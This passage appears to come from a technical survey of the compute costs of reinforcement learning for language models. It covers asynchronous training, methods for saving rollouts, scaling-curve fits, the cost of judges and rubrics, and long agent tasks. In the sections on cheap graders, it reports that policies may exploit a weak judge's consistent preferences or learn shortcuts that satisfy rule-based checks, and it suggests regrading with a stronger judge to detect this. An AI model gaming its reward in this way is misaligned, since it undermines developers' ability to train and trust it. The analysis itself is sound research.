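| PipelineRL | 128 H100s | About 2 times, to the same reward | Test scores similar to other published runs | About 49 updates for the oldest tokens |
| APRIL | 8 MI300s | 1.08–1.44 times, generation only | Similar or higher test accuracy | At most five policies per rollout |
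| DORA | 128 H800s | Up to 2.12 times | Similar training reward over 100 steps | Limit of three updates |
| ReFlow | Up to 128 H800s | 1.07–2.06 times, counting replayed tokens | Similar training reward | Limit of one update |
| Single-rollout training | Not reported | Not reported | Higher test scores than GRPO | No fixed limit, but masks extreme ratios |
| WAR | 16 H100s | 1.4–1.6 times, generation only | Not measured | None |

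These speed-ups measure different things against different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But they suggest that a developer with a simple synchronous system and very uneven rollouts could often train about twice as fast. A developer who already schedules rollouts well has less idle time to recover.

The gain also partly duplicates the gain from faster inference engines. Speculative decoding helped less when Iso and colleagues at Nvidia ran generation and training at the same time, because the trainer spent only 10.4 seconds of each 75-second step waiting for generation.

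When generation and training overlap, it may be better to use a faster engine to free GPUs. That test used 12 machines for generation and 4 for training. If generation became 1.5 times faster, 8 machines could produce the same rollouts, and the run would need 12 machines instead of 16. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because each remaining generation GPU would decode more rollouts at once, and speculative decoding works less well with larger batches.

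### A comparison that would settle the choice

Piché and colleagues describe learning speed as the improvement from each rollout multiplied by the number of rollouts per hour. An asynchronous system can process more rollouts per hour but improve less from each one. If it processes twice as many rollouts per GPU-hour but needs 30% more to reach the same score, its overall speedup is 2 / 1.3, or about 1.54 times. If it needs twice as many rollouts, there is no speedup.

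A useful comparison would therefore train every system to the same score on separate test problems and count the GPU-hours, including idle time and failed runs. All the systems would use the same base model, tasks, grader, inference engine, total number of GPUs and corrections for numerical mismatch, but the researchers would choose the best split of GPUs and staleness limit for each one. The synchronous system should include tail batching and speculative decoding, so that the asynchronous systems aren't compared with a weak baseline.

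The runs would need to be long. GRPO collapsed after 160 steps in the tests by Hou and colleagues, and the advantage of single rollouts took about 400 steps to appear, so DORA's 100-step comparison could have missed either effect. A thousand steps with several random seeds would be more convincing. The comparison should also cover both short mathematics answers and long agent tasks, because idle time depends on how much rollout lengths vary.

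Papers on asynchronous training and replay should report the number of generated tokens alongside GPU-hours. If an asynchronous system needs fewer GPU-hours but just as many tokens, it has only reduced idle time, and its cost will still rise as rollouts get longer. If ReFlow reaches the same score with fewer generated tokens, replay has reduced the inference that training requires.

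## How many rollouts learning requires

A policy can need millions of rollouts to learn a skill, and it learns nothing from many of them. On tasks with clear right answers, methods that avoid such rollouts have often reached similar accuracy with between a half and a sixth as many. Few researchers have tried these methods on agents. Researchers have also made some progress in predicting the result of an expensive run from a cheaper one, but mostly for runs only two or three times as long as the cheaper one.

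### Groups with identical scores

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same score, even though the group costs as much to generate and grade as any other. If eight attempts all succeed, training doesn't favor any of them, even if one contains a much better argument than the others.

More rollouts are wasted as the policy improves, because more tasks become easy. Suppose a batch has 32 tasks with eight rollouts each, and the policy solves half the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 99% of the time. On average, about 15 of the 32 groups will have identical scores, so nearly half the rollouts contribute nothing to learning.

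DAPO, the variant of GRPO used in some of the APRIL tests, uses dynamic sampling to fill each batch with informative groups. It discards groups whose rollouts all have the same score and generates new ones until the batch is full. Generating the discarded groups still takes compute.

### Discarding rollouts or avoiding them

Other methods try to spend less on uninformative groups. Gholipour and colleagues give these results for five of them:

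| Method | What it does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| PODS | Generates a large batch and trains on the part where scores vary most | Reaches peak accuracy at least 1.7 times sooner |
| GRESO | Skips tasks that past scores suggest will be uninformative | Up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts |
| VIGOR | Gives more rollouts to tasks with mixed scores | 2.3 times fewer rollouts to reach a target |
| ESPO | Stops rollouts that seem bound to fail | Over 20% fewer tokens |
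| POPO | Replaces uninformative groups with older, informative ones | Matches methods that generate extra groups, with about 30% of their rollouts |

PODS saves time only in the update, since it has already generated the rollouts it discards. The other four reduce generation, so they can save much more when generation takes most of the step.

GRESO predicts which tasks will be uninformative before generating any rollouts, using scores already collected for each task. These predictions go out of date because a task's success rate changes with the policy. The KGPS method accounts for this by increasing the uncertainty of its estimate for a task as the policy changes, and it used 83% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. Removing a task permanently is riskier, because the system will not detect a later drop in the policy's performance on it.

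Training time falls by a smaller proportion than the number of rollouts. GRESO made generation 2.4 times faster and overall training twice as fast. MoPPS, which also predicts difficulty, used 75–79% fewer rollouts but made training only 1.8 times faster. Updating the model still takes time, and a synchronous system still has to wait for the longest remaining rollout.

### Testing a task before spending more on it

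*VIGOR*, the method in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), starts by running a few rollouts on every task and measuring how much their scores vary. It then keeps the tasks with the most variation and runs a larger number of new rollouts on each. After several rounds, it trains on all the rollouts it has generated.

For example, suppose it starts with 64 tasks and 4 rollouts each, and in each later round it keeps half the tasks and doubles the number of new rollouts:

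- Round 1 generates 64 × 4 = 256 rollouts.
- Round 2 generates 32 × 8 = 256.
- Round 3 generates 16 × 16 = 256.

The 16 most uncertain tasks end up with 28 rollouts each, and the total is 768. Giving every task 28 rollouts would take 1,792.

A small first round can miss hard tasks that the policy is just beginning to solve. If the policy solves a task 10% of the time, four attempts will all fail with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and the results will look the same as for an impossible task. The rounds also run one after another, so a synchronous system may have to wait for its slowest rollouts several times in each step.

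### Stopping early and reusing old rollouts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, look for signs of failure while the policy is still writing. For each token, they calculate

g = log(probability of the most likely token) − log(probability of the chosen token)

g is zero when the policy chooses its most likely token and larger when it chooses an unlikely one. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.6 and the chosen token 0.1, g is about 1.8. ESPO keeps a running average of g, adjusted for its usual size, and stops the rollout when that average is too high given the score a value model predicts. The trainer then treats the rollout as a failure.

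In tests on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, ESPO, which stops some rollouts early, used 839 million rollout tokens over 500 steps, 22% fewer than the 1,072 million used by ordinary PPO. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was slightly higher, at 46.3% against 45.3%. When the researchers stopped rollouts at random at the same rate, accuracy was 42.4%, so it matters which rollouts are stopped. Gholipour and colleagues report a 2.7% rate of stopping rollouts that would have succeeded.

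POPO, the method in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026), instead reuses older groups of rollouts to replace groups whose rollouts all received the same score. ReFlow also replays old rollouts, but to help keep training GPUs busy. POPO prefers recent groups and corrects for changes in the policy since those groups were generated.

These results may not carry over to agents. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues includes 29 methods with measured learning gains, but researchers tested only six of them on interactive tasks. Stopping a rollout early is especially risky on these tasks, because an agent can recover from a mistake or earn its whole score with a late action. Tasks that give partial credit also produce fewer groups with identical scores, so filtering out those groups saves less.

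### The scaling study by Khatri and colleagues

A method that saves rollouts early in training may be a poor choice for a long run. Khatri and colleagues therefore compared whole learning curves, mostly using an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They first changed one design choice at a time in a basic recipe similar to GRPO, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Their longest run of ScaleRL used 100,000 GPU-hours.

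They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the average success rate on held-out problems after compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Unlike the straight line behind Ord's 10,000-fold estimate, this curve eventually flattens.

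| Choice | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| Using larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| Using a larger mixture-of-experts model | Much higher | Passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of its training compute |
| Using 32-bit numbers in the final layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 in the basic recipe | Not always faster |
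| Replacing DAPO's objective with CISPO, which caps importance ratios | Higher in the basic recipe | Faster in ScaleRL |
| Using PipelineRL instead of generating several batches at a time | Similar | Much faster |
| Changing how the trainer normalizes advantages | Similar | Similar |

Khatri and colleagues describe the choice of training tasks as mainly affecting speed. Their early tests don't clearly support this, because the fitted ceiling rose when they left groups with identical scores out of the loss calculation, and also when they permanently dropped tasks the policy had solved at least 90% of the time.

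Most of the differences in ceiling shrank in the second set of tests, where undoing any one choice in ScaleRL had little effect on the ceiling and mainly slowed learning. For example, the 32-bit final layer made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL, but it helped the larger model. A choice that looks important in one recipe may therefore be unnecessary in another. Three repeated runs gave an error margin of ±0.02 for the ceiling, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

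The study held the training problems fixed within each comparison, so these curves can't measure the effect of better and more varied tasks. Denain, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that much of the progress in reinforcement learning since o1 probably came from such tasks.

### How many rollouts each task should get

With the total batch size fixed, Khatri and colleagues found that using 8, 16, 24 or 32 rollouts per task made almost no difference. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested a much wider range, from 8 to 2,048. Their experiments used three base models and about 120,000 GPU-hours. They divided the rollout budget into three parts:

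total rollouts = tasks per step × rollouts per task × steps

With a million rollouts and 32 tasks per step, a researcher can run a group of 8 rollouts on each task for about 3,900 steps, or a group of 512 for about 61 steps. Cheng and colleagues found that training with small groups made faster progress at first but stopped improving sooner. The best group size increased with the budget and then leveled off. On the easier problems, groups larger than 512 gave no additional benefit, and on the harder ones the benefit ended at a smaller size.

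Larger groups helped the policy succeed more consistently on easy problems and find rare correct solutions on hard ones, which the base model solved at most 6.25% of the time. In the earlier calculation, groups of 8 needed fewer rollouts than groups of 64 to produce the mixed scores that the policy can learn from, but that calculation doesn't account for how long the policy will keep improving.

Small groups do best on small compute budgets, which may explain why Bansal and colleagues found that groups of 5 needed much less compute than groups of 64. The best group size depends on the base model and the problems, so researchers can't simply copy it from another experiment.

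### The cost of reaching a set quality

Gholipour and colleagues prefer to measure C(q), the accelerator-hours needed to first reach a chosen quality q. This puts methods for faster execution and methods for faster learning on the same scale. They recommend plotting C(q) for a range of targets because the best method can change with the target.

With the curve that Khatri and colleagues use, the formula is

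C(q) = C_mid × ((q − R₀) / (A − q))^(1/B)

Suppose two methods both start at 25% and have B = 1. The quick method has a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 55%. The slow method has a C_mid of 2,000 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 65%.

| Target score | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,000 GPU-hours | 1,200 GPU-hours |
| 45% | 2,000 GPU-hours | 2,000 GPU-hours |
| 50% | 5,000 GPU-hours | 3,333 GPU-hours |
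| 60% | Never reaches it | 14,000 GPU-hours |

A researcher who stopped both runs after 1,000 hours would choose the quick method, even though it can't reach 60%. Khatri and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal in real runs, where shorter length limits and smaller batches gave better results early but worse results later than longer limits and larger batches. Similarly, random stopping in the ESPO tests produced shorter rollouts than ordinary PPO but scored below 45% on AIME, so by this measure it is worse than PPO for a target of 45%.

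Most papers don't provide enough data for such a comparison. Only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey have measured gains in both execution and learning. Another 17 have measured gains only in learning, so a reader can't tell how much time they save. Ten of the 12 are methods for early stopping or choosing tasks, where researchers have an obvious reason to measure both.

### Predicting the rest of a run

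If short runs predicted the results of long ones, researchers could test many ideas with little compute and run only the best at full length. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. For the larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

Comparing ten recipes in full runs of 16,000 hours each takes 160,000 hours of compute. Stopping each run at 8,000 hours and then finishing only the best one takes 88,000 hours, a saving of 45%.

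The ceiling is especially hard to predict. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* notes that researchers can't identify it reliably unless the run is long enough for the curve to flatten. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an S-shaped curve and a straight line fitted the first 200 steps of two runs almost equally well. Extending each run to step 350 took about 1.2 million more rollouts. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and coding flattened like the S-shaped curve. Predictions were also less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had an easier prediction task because their held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

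A smooth curve also can't predict a collapse. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that the S-shaped curve described most runs but not the unstable ones, so for those it used the best score before the collapse as the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues kept their first tests short partly because some choices became unstable in longer runs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), which trains models to prove theorems, found that its fitted ceilings varied by only 1.1% when it left out some of the data, but it still treats the fits as a supplement to long runs, not a replacement.

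### Predicting a large model from a small one

Researchers could save far more by experimenting on smaller models, but the evidence for this is weaker. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) tested a rule for predicting models' scores after reinforcement learning without using results from training them. The errors were 1.4 to 3.7 points for three models similar in size to the one used to set up the rule. Predictions were worse for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the error reached 10.2 points for a Llama model. Even the smaller errors are too large for choosing between algorithms such as ESPO and PPO, whose average scores differed by about two points.

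Good settings may be easier to predict than final scores. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate for game-playing agents followed power laws in training compute. A larger run set up using these laws scored a record 54.0% on Craftax, a game benchmark. These agents were not language models, so the same laws may not apply to reasoning or coding.

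In pretraining research, finding a reliable scaling law from small models can require trying many combinations of settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. With only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they couldn't find a reliable law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Smaller models were more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

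If reinforcement learning behaves the same way, a quick comparison on a small model may only show which algorithm happened to get better settings. Trying 256 combinations at the scale Khatri and colleagues used, 3,500 GPU-hours each, would take about 900,000 GPU-hours, more than twice their whole study. Pretraining researchers can use models that train in less than an hour on one GPU, but models that small would rarely solve the reasoning tasks that language models train on, so almost every group of rollouts would have identical scores. The chess study avoided this with a task that models with 20 million parameters could learn. But it used only GRPO, so it doesn't show whether an algorithm that works better on small chess models would also work better on a large language model.

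## What grading adds to the cost

The policy can't learn from a rollout until the rollout has a score. In published training runs, scoring has taken from 5% of a step's time, for mathematics answers that a program can check, to about half, for medical answers that a large judge model checks point by point. Cheaper graders also save time, but a policy learns whatever its grader rewards, even by mistake.

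### Types of grader

| Grader | Work for each rollout | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text or symbolic check | Compares the final answer with a known one | Very little processor time |
| Program tests | Runs the policy's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment | Processor time and waiting |
| Learned reward model | Reads the rollout in one pass and outputs a score | Prefill |
| Judge model | Reads the rollout and writes out its reasoning before scoring | Prefill and decode |
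| Inspecting agent | Opens files, runs code and checks results over many turns | A rollout of its own |

The order is only a rough guide, because a slow test suite can take longer to run than a small reward model. In the RollPacker tests, Gao and colleagues allowed 2 seconds for checking a mathematics answer and 30 seconds for running code.

### The token cost of a judge

Judge models often score against a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. The cost of judging one rollout is

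cost = V × (K / m) × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out)

Here V is the number of votes, K the number of criteria and m the number of criteria the judge checks in each call. T_in and T_out are the numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes per call, and p_in and p_out are the prices per input and output token.

Suppose a judge reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 in a single call that covers the whole rubric, and the trainer averages three votes. That makes 60,000 tokens read and 6,000 written. At an assumed $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, grading costs 9 cents per rollout. For 5.3 million rollouts, as many as R1-Zero generated, grading would cost about $477,000, more than twice DeepSeek's price for the whole run.

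The three votes use the same prompt, so prefix reuse can avoid most of the repeated processing. If reused tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the cost falls to 5.4 cents. On a developer's own chips, the judge's output tokens usually matter more than its input tokens, because decoding is slow. If the policy generated all 20,000 tokens of the rollout, the three votes increase the number of generated tokens by 30%.

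Checking 12 criteria in separate calls of the same size would raise the cost from 9 cents to $1.08. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this approach and a cheaper one, scoring every criterion in one call. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a compromise of up to four criteria per call. Another option is to check fewer criteria. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), judging half the criteria reduced requests by 49%.

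### Grading's share of training time

Gao and colleagues timed each stage of training for a 14-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task. Grading's highest share in the table comes from *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), which introduced a rubric-based method called RuscaRL. Each training step in that experiment used 64 medical prompts with eight rollouts each. A judge model graded each rollout on about 11.5 criteria, with a separate call for each criterion, which came to 5,888 calls per step. Grading took 60 seconds, compared with 40 for generation and 15 for the update.

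| Training run | Grader | Grading's share of step time |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model, mathematics | Answer checker | 5% |
| 14B model, general questions | 7B judge | 7% |
| 14B model, code | Program tests | 13% |
| 14B model, code, with tail batching | Program tests | 22% |
| RuscaRL, 7B model | Faster 30B judge | 25% |
| RuscaRL, 7B model | 32B judge | 52% |

The two experiments with judges differ so much partly because their judges differed in size relative to the policy. Gao and colleagues used a judge half the size of the policy. The RuscaRL experiment used a 32B judge that was more than four times as large as the policy and ran many times per rollout. RuscaRL's answers were also short, at no more than 4,096 tokens, which kept generation time low.

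Grading roughly quadrupled the GPU time per training step in the RuscaRL paper. The paper describes the increase as roughly a doubling, which is accurate for elapsed time but doesn't count the eight GPUs that ran the judge, in addition to the eight used for training. With an instant grader, a step would take 55 seconds on 8 GPUs, or 440 GPU-seconds. With the judge, it took 115 seconds on 16 GPUs, or 1,840 GPU-seconds.

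By the paper's formula, scoring some rollouts while others are still running would reduce a step to max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 seconds. Grading would still take longer than generation, so a faster engine for the policy would save no time.

Other reports describe the same problem but don't give grading's share of the total. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states that judge calls "dominate wall-clock time". In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 500 training steps took 25.0 hours with fixed rubrics and 59.7 hours with a method that adds new criteria during training. That method also generates extra rollouts, so grading doesn't account for the whole difference. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute part of the grading time to slow responses from the outside service that ran the judge and to limits on simultaneous calls.

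### Idle judges and slow tests

A judge model can slow training and still be idle most of the time, because rollouts finish at irregular times. In one RollArt test, Gao and colleagues reserved four H800 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter judge and used 28 for rollouts. The judge's GPUs averaged 7.4% utilization.

They then tried running the judge on a shared pool of machines that grows and shrinks with demand. In a test with 16 GPUs, this raised utilization of the judge's GPUs from 6% to 88% and cut rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds. Rollouts sped up because the four GPUs previously reserved for the judge could join the four already generating rollouts. The pool's own cost should be small, since four GPUs at 6% utilization do about as much work as a quarter of one busy GPU. Sending rollouts to the pool took 0.01 seconds per call on average.

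RollPacker deals with idle judges by running them on the same GPUs as the policy. To save GPU memory, it keeps much of the judge in the host computer's memory and loads it layer by layer as needed.

For code, the delay came mostly from failing programs. About 5% of prompts reached the 30-second limit, and those rollouts scored zero anyway. Once tail batching had shortened generation, these waits helped to raise grading from 13% to 22% of training time. RollPacker therefore adjusts the limit for each test:

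limit = min(max(2 s, 1.5 × slowest correct run so far), 30 s)

If the slowest correct program so far took 4 seconds, the system stops new programs after 6 seconds. This made generation and grading together 1.6 times faster on average, but an unusually slow correct program would now score zero.

RollPacker also scores each rollout as soon as it finishes. Adding all these grading changes to tail batching made steps another 1.55 times faster for the 7-billion-parameter model, which had the shortest rollouts, but only 1.12 times faster for the 32-billion-parameter model, which had the longest. Faster grading helps less when rollouts are long, because generation takes up more of the step.

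### PaperBench

Evaluations can need far more grading per rollout than training does. In PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code itself. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 12-hour attempt by an agent using o1 costs $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20.

Grading starts with running the agent's code on a fresh machine, so that the agent can't just type in the expected results. A judge model then checks the work against a rubric with an average of 416 criteria per paper. For each criterion, it reads the paper, the full rubric and the ten most relevant files. In total, the judge reads about 50 million tokens and writes about 2 million per paper, or roughly 120,000 and 4,800 per criterion.

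To compare judges, the researchers graded attempts at five papers by hand. They measured each judge's accuracy with the F1 score. Wrong passes and wrong failures both lower the score, and a perfect judge gets 1. Random grading scored 0.49.

| Judge | F1 score | Grading cost per paper | Grading's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | 14% |
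| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | 23% |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | 67% |

With o3-mini as judge, grading all 20 papers costs $1,320. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the full evaluation at about $9,500. With o1 as judge, grading alone would cost $16,600, twice as much as the rollouts, for an F1 score only 0.01 higher than o3-mini's. GPT-4o cost almost twice as much as o3-mini and was less accurate.

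A simpler version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, checks whether the code looks right without running it. Grading costs $10 per paper, and Starace and colleagues expect rollouts to cost half as much as on the full benchmark. But o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so the cheaper test is a poor substitute for the full one. An experimental judge reduced grading costs about tenfold in preliminary tests.

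These costs are manageable for an occasional evaluation but not for training. Generating 512 PaperBench attempts for one training step would cost about $205,000, and grading them with o3-mini would add about $34,000.

### Cheap graders and the quality of training

The RuscaRL experiments tested how the choice of judge affects training. The researchers measured how well five judges agreed with human experts on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each judge and tested it on 500 HealthBench medical questions, with GPT-4.1 scoring the answers. The policy scored 23.4 before training.

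| Judge during training | Agreement with experts | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.80 | 56.6 |

Switching the judge from Qwen3-32B to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, cut grading from 60 to 18 seconds per step. The policy lost 7.5 points of a 33-point gain, though the paper calls the loss in quality slight. A researcher who needs a score of 55 may never reach it with the faster judge. Using a judge larger than Qwen3-32B made almost no difference.

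Agreement with experts was a poor guide to which judge to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120B had the same kappa, but the policies trained with them scored 7.7 points apart, possibly because the kind of mistake a judge makes matters more than the number. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many rollouts, but a policy can exploit a consistent preference, such as one for longer answers.

The lower scores could mean that the policy exploited the weaker judges or that noisy grading slowed its learning. A researcher could distinguish the two by regrading a sample of rollouts with a stronger judge throughout training. If the weaker judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's scores fall, the policy is probably exploiting the weaker one. At PaperBench prices, grading every attempt with o3-mini and regrading one in 20 with o1 would cost about $108 per attempt on average, compared with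 $830 for using o1 throughout.

A small judge can also work well with the right training. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts with a 1.7-billion-parameter model fitted with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe, compared with 25.0 hours for the larger judge, and the policy trained with the probe scored higher (0.643 compared with 0.594). Training the probe took 500 answers labeled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43. However, GPT-4o also scored the final policies, which may have favored the policy trained with the probe, since the probe had learned from GPT-4o's labels.

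Fixed checks have weaknesses too. The RuscaRL paper warns of shallow compliance, where an answer meets a rule about format or keywords but doesn't serve the instruction's purpose. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared rule-based scoring with a judge model for training an agent to use presentation software. The agent trained with rules succeeded on 43% of training tasks but only 30% of test tasks, while the one trained with the judge succeeded on 21% of training tasks and 36% of test tasks. The agent trained with rules may have learned shortcuts that worked only on the training tasks.

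Grading that makes each training step slower can reduce the total time needed to reach a given score. Zhang and colleagues rewrite criteria that all rollouts meet or all fail, since these can't separate good rollouts from bad ones. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of rollout groups with differing scores from 75% to 85%. Their full method, which also generates extra rollouts, took 1.8 times as long per step as training with fixed rubrics. But after 250 steps and 22.5 hours, it scored higher than the fixed-rubric method did after 500 steps and 25.0 hours.

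### Tasks without a simple check

Grading will probably take a larger share of the cost as developers train agents on research, writing and other work that a program can't check. A longer piece of work gives the judge more to read and usually more criteria to check. If the length and the number of criteria both double, a judge that checks one criterion per call has to read four times as much. PaperBench limits the reading by showing the judge only ten files at a time.

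Grading may still add less to training time than to cost, because a judge can check hundreds of criteria in parallel, while a policy has to generate a rollout one token at a time. Faster inference engines speed up both generation and judge models but not program tests, so tests will tend to take up a larger share of the time as engines improve.

Grading's future share of the cost depends largely on whether the judge has to be as capable as the policy. If a judge of fixed ability is good enough, that share will shrink, because the judge's price should fall quickly while frontier rollouts stay expensive. PaperBench offers some evidence that a less capable model can be good enough. o3-mini graded almost as accurately as o1, though as an agent in the benchmark's main setup it scored only 2.6%, compared with 13.2% for o1.

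But o3-mini had a detailed rubric to follow. Each rubric took several weeks to prepare with help from an author of the original paper, and training would require rubrics for thousands of tasks. Developers can have a model write them instead, as the RuscaRL researchers did with GPT-4.1 for subjects other than medicine. This is much cheaper, but any mistake in a rubric affects every rollout that the judge scores with it.

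## Whether longer tasks make experiments more expensive

Longer tasks make each rollout more expensive, and the cost can grow faster than the task's length. In METR's tests, agents' successful attempts stayed cheap compared with human labor even as the tasks got longer. But a research group has to pay for every rollout, whether or not it succeeds, and if the cost stays at a constant fraction of human pay, longer tasks still cost more. Training on shorter tasks can avoid much of the expense if the policy can apply what it learns to longer ones.

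### How cost grows with the number of turns

Prefix reuse saves more as rollouts get longer. If an agent takes n turns and each adds m tokens to its context, an engine without prefix reuse processes a total of

m × (1 + 2 + … + n) = m × n(n + 1) / 2

Without prefix reuse, the model reprocesses the whole history at every turn, so a task with 100 turns of 2,000 tokens each requires processing 10.1 million tokens, compared with 200,000 with reuse. Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total without reuse, to 40.2 million, but only doubles the total with reuse.

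SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* gives an idea of how much real agents depend on the cache. It covers 393 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each with at least 20 requests to the model. The median request had 142,000 input tokens, and the median output was 444 tokens. In the tests of PEARL, decoding a token took about 80 times as long as prefilling one. At that ratio, processing 142,000 tokens without the cache would take about four times as long as writing the 444.

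Even with prefix reuse, the engine reads more cache for each new token as the context grows. Over the 100 turns, the context averages 101,000 tokens, and its cache takes up 33 GB for Llama-3-70B. Over 200 turns, the cache averages 66 GB. The longer rollout also decodes twice as many tokens, so it reads about four times as much cache in total.

Fewer rollouts also fit in a batch when contexts are longer. With the same model, eight H100s can hold seven rollouts of 200,000 tokens but only three of 400,000.

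Costs grow similarly for researchers who pay for a model by the token. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, the 100-turn rollout costs as much as 1.19 million tokens at full price. The 200-turn rollout costs as much as 4.38 million, or 3.7 times the cost of the 100-turn rollout.

### Time that more chips can't save

The turns of a rollout have to run in order, because each action depends on the results of earlier ones. If each of 100 turns takes 10 seconds of decoding and 5 seconds of tool use, the rollout takes 25 minutes. Doubling the decoding speed cuts this to about 17 minutes. Adding GPUs lets more rollouts run at once, but beyond a certain point it doesn't make any of them finish sooner.

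Each rollout also needs its own sandbox. A batch of 512 such rollouts would use 213 sandbox-hours, although each sandbox would be idle two-thirds of the time while the model decoded. Doubling the number of turns would at least double the sandbox-hours.

Some agents save time by giving parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel, and they did so in 44% of the sessions SemiAnalysis collected. But this works only for tasks that can be divided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its long tasks are hard for people to split up. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

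In training, the length of a rollout also limits how often the policy can update. If every rollout takes time T and can be at most s updates old when the trainer uses it, then a run takes at least

minimum time = number of updates × T / (s + 1)

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent is five times as fast, a task that takes a person 20 hours takes the agent four. A synchronous run of 1,000 updates on such tasks would take at least 4,000 hours, or 167 days. An asynchronous run with a staleness limit of three updates would take at least 42 days, no matter how many GPUs the group had. A system that changes the weights during a rollout, such as PipelineRL, could go faster by allowing the tokens at the start of each rollout to come from older weights.

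### Failed attempts on long tasks

A policy is also more likely to fail on longer tasks, and a failed rollout can cost as much as a successful one. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, models this with a formula based on earlier work by Ord:

P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

An agent that retries until it succeeds needs 2^(t / h) attempts on average, where t is the time the task takes a human and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Stakenborg assumed a horizon of five hours, 80 model calls per hour of human work, 22 cents per call, and a person who costs $150 an hour. The agent's figures include some human review.

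| Task length | Attempts per success | Agent's cost per success | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1.7 | $195 | $600 |
| 8 hours | 3.0 | $597 | $1,200 |
| 16 hours | 9.2 | $3,286 | $2,400 |
| 40 hours | 256 | $243,000 | $6,000 |

Cheaper calls reduce these costs proportionally, while a longer horizon exponentially reduces the number of attempts. Stakenborg also considered splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight parts, which lowered the agent's cost from 4.3 times the human cost to between one and two times, including the work of handing over each part.

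The model, which Stakenborg later revised, assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. METR's results don't fit this assumption well. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. Retrying doesn't change the result for either group, so the model predicts the cost of individual tasks poorly.

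It still helps explain why training far beyond a policy's horizon is so expensive. Under GRPO, the policy learns only from mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. The table uses the same formula for groups of eight rollouts and assumes that a rollout's cost is proportional to the task's length.

| Task length | Success rate | Rollouts per mixed group | Relative cost per mixed group |
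|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 8.1 | 1 |
| 2 times the horizon | 25% | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 times the horizon | 6.3% | 20 | 9.8 |
| 8 times the horizon | 0.4% | 260 | 257 |

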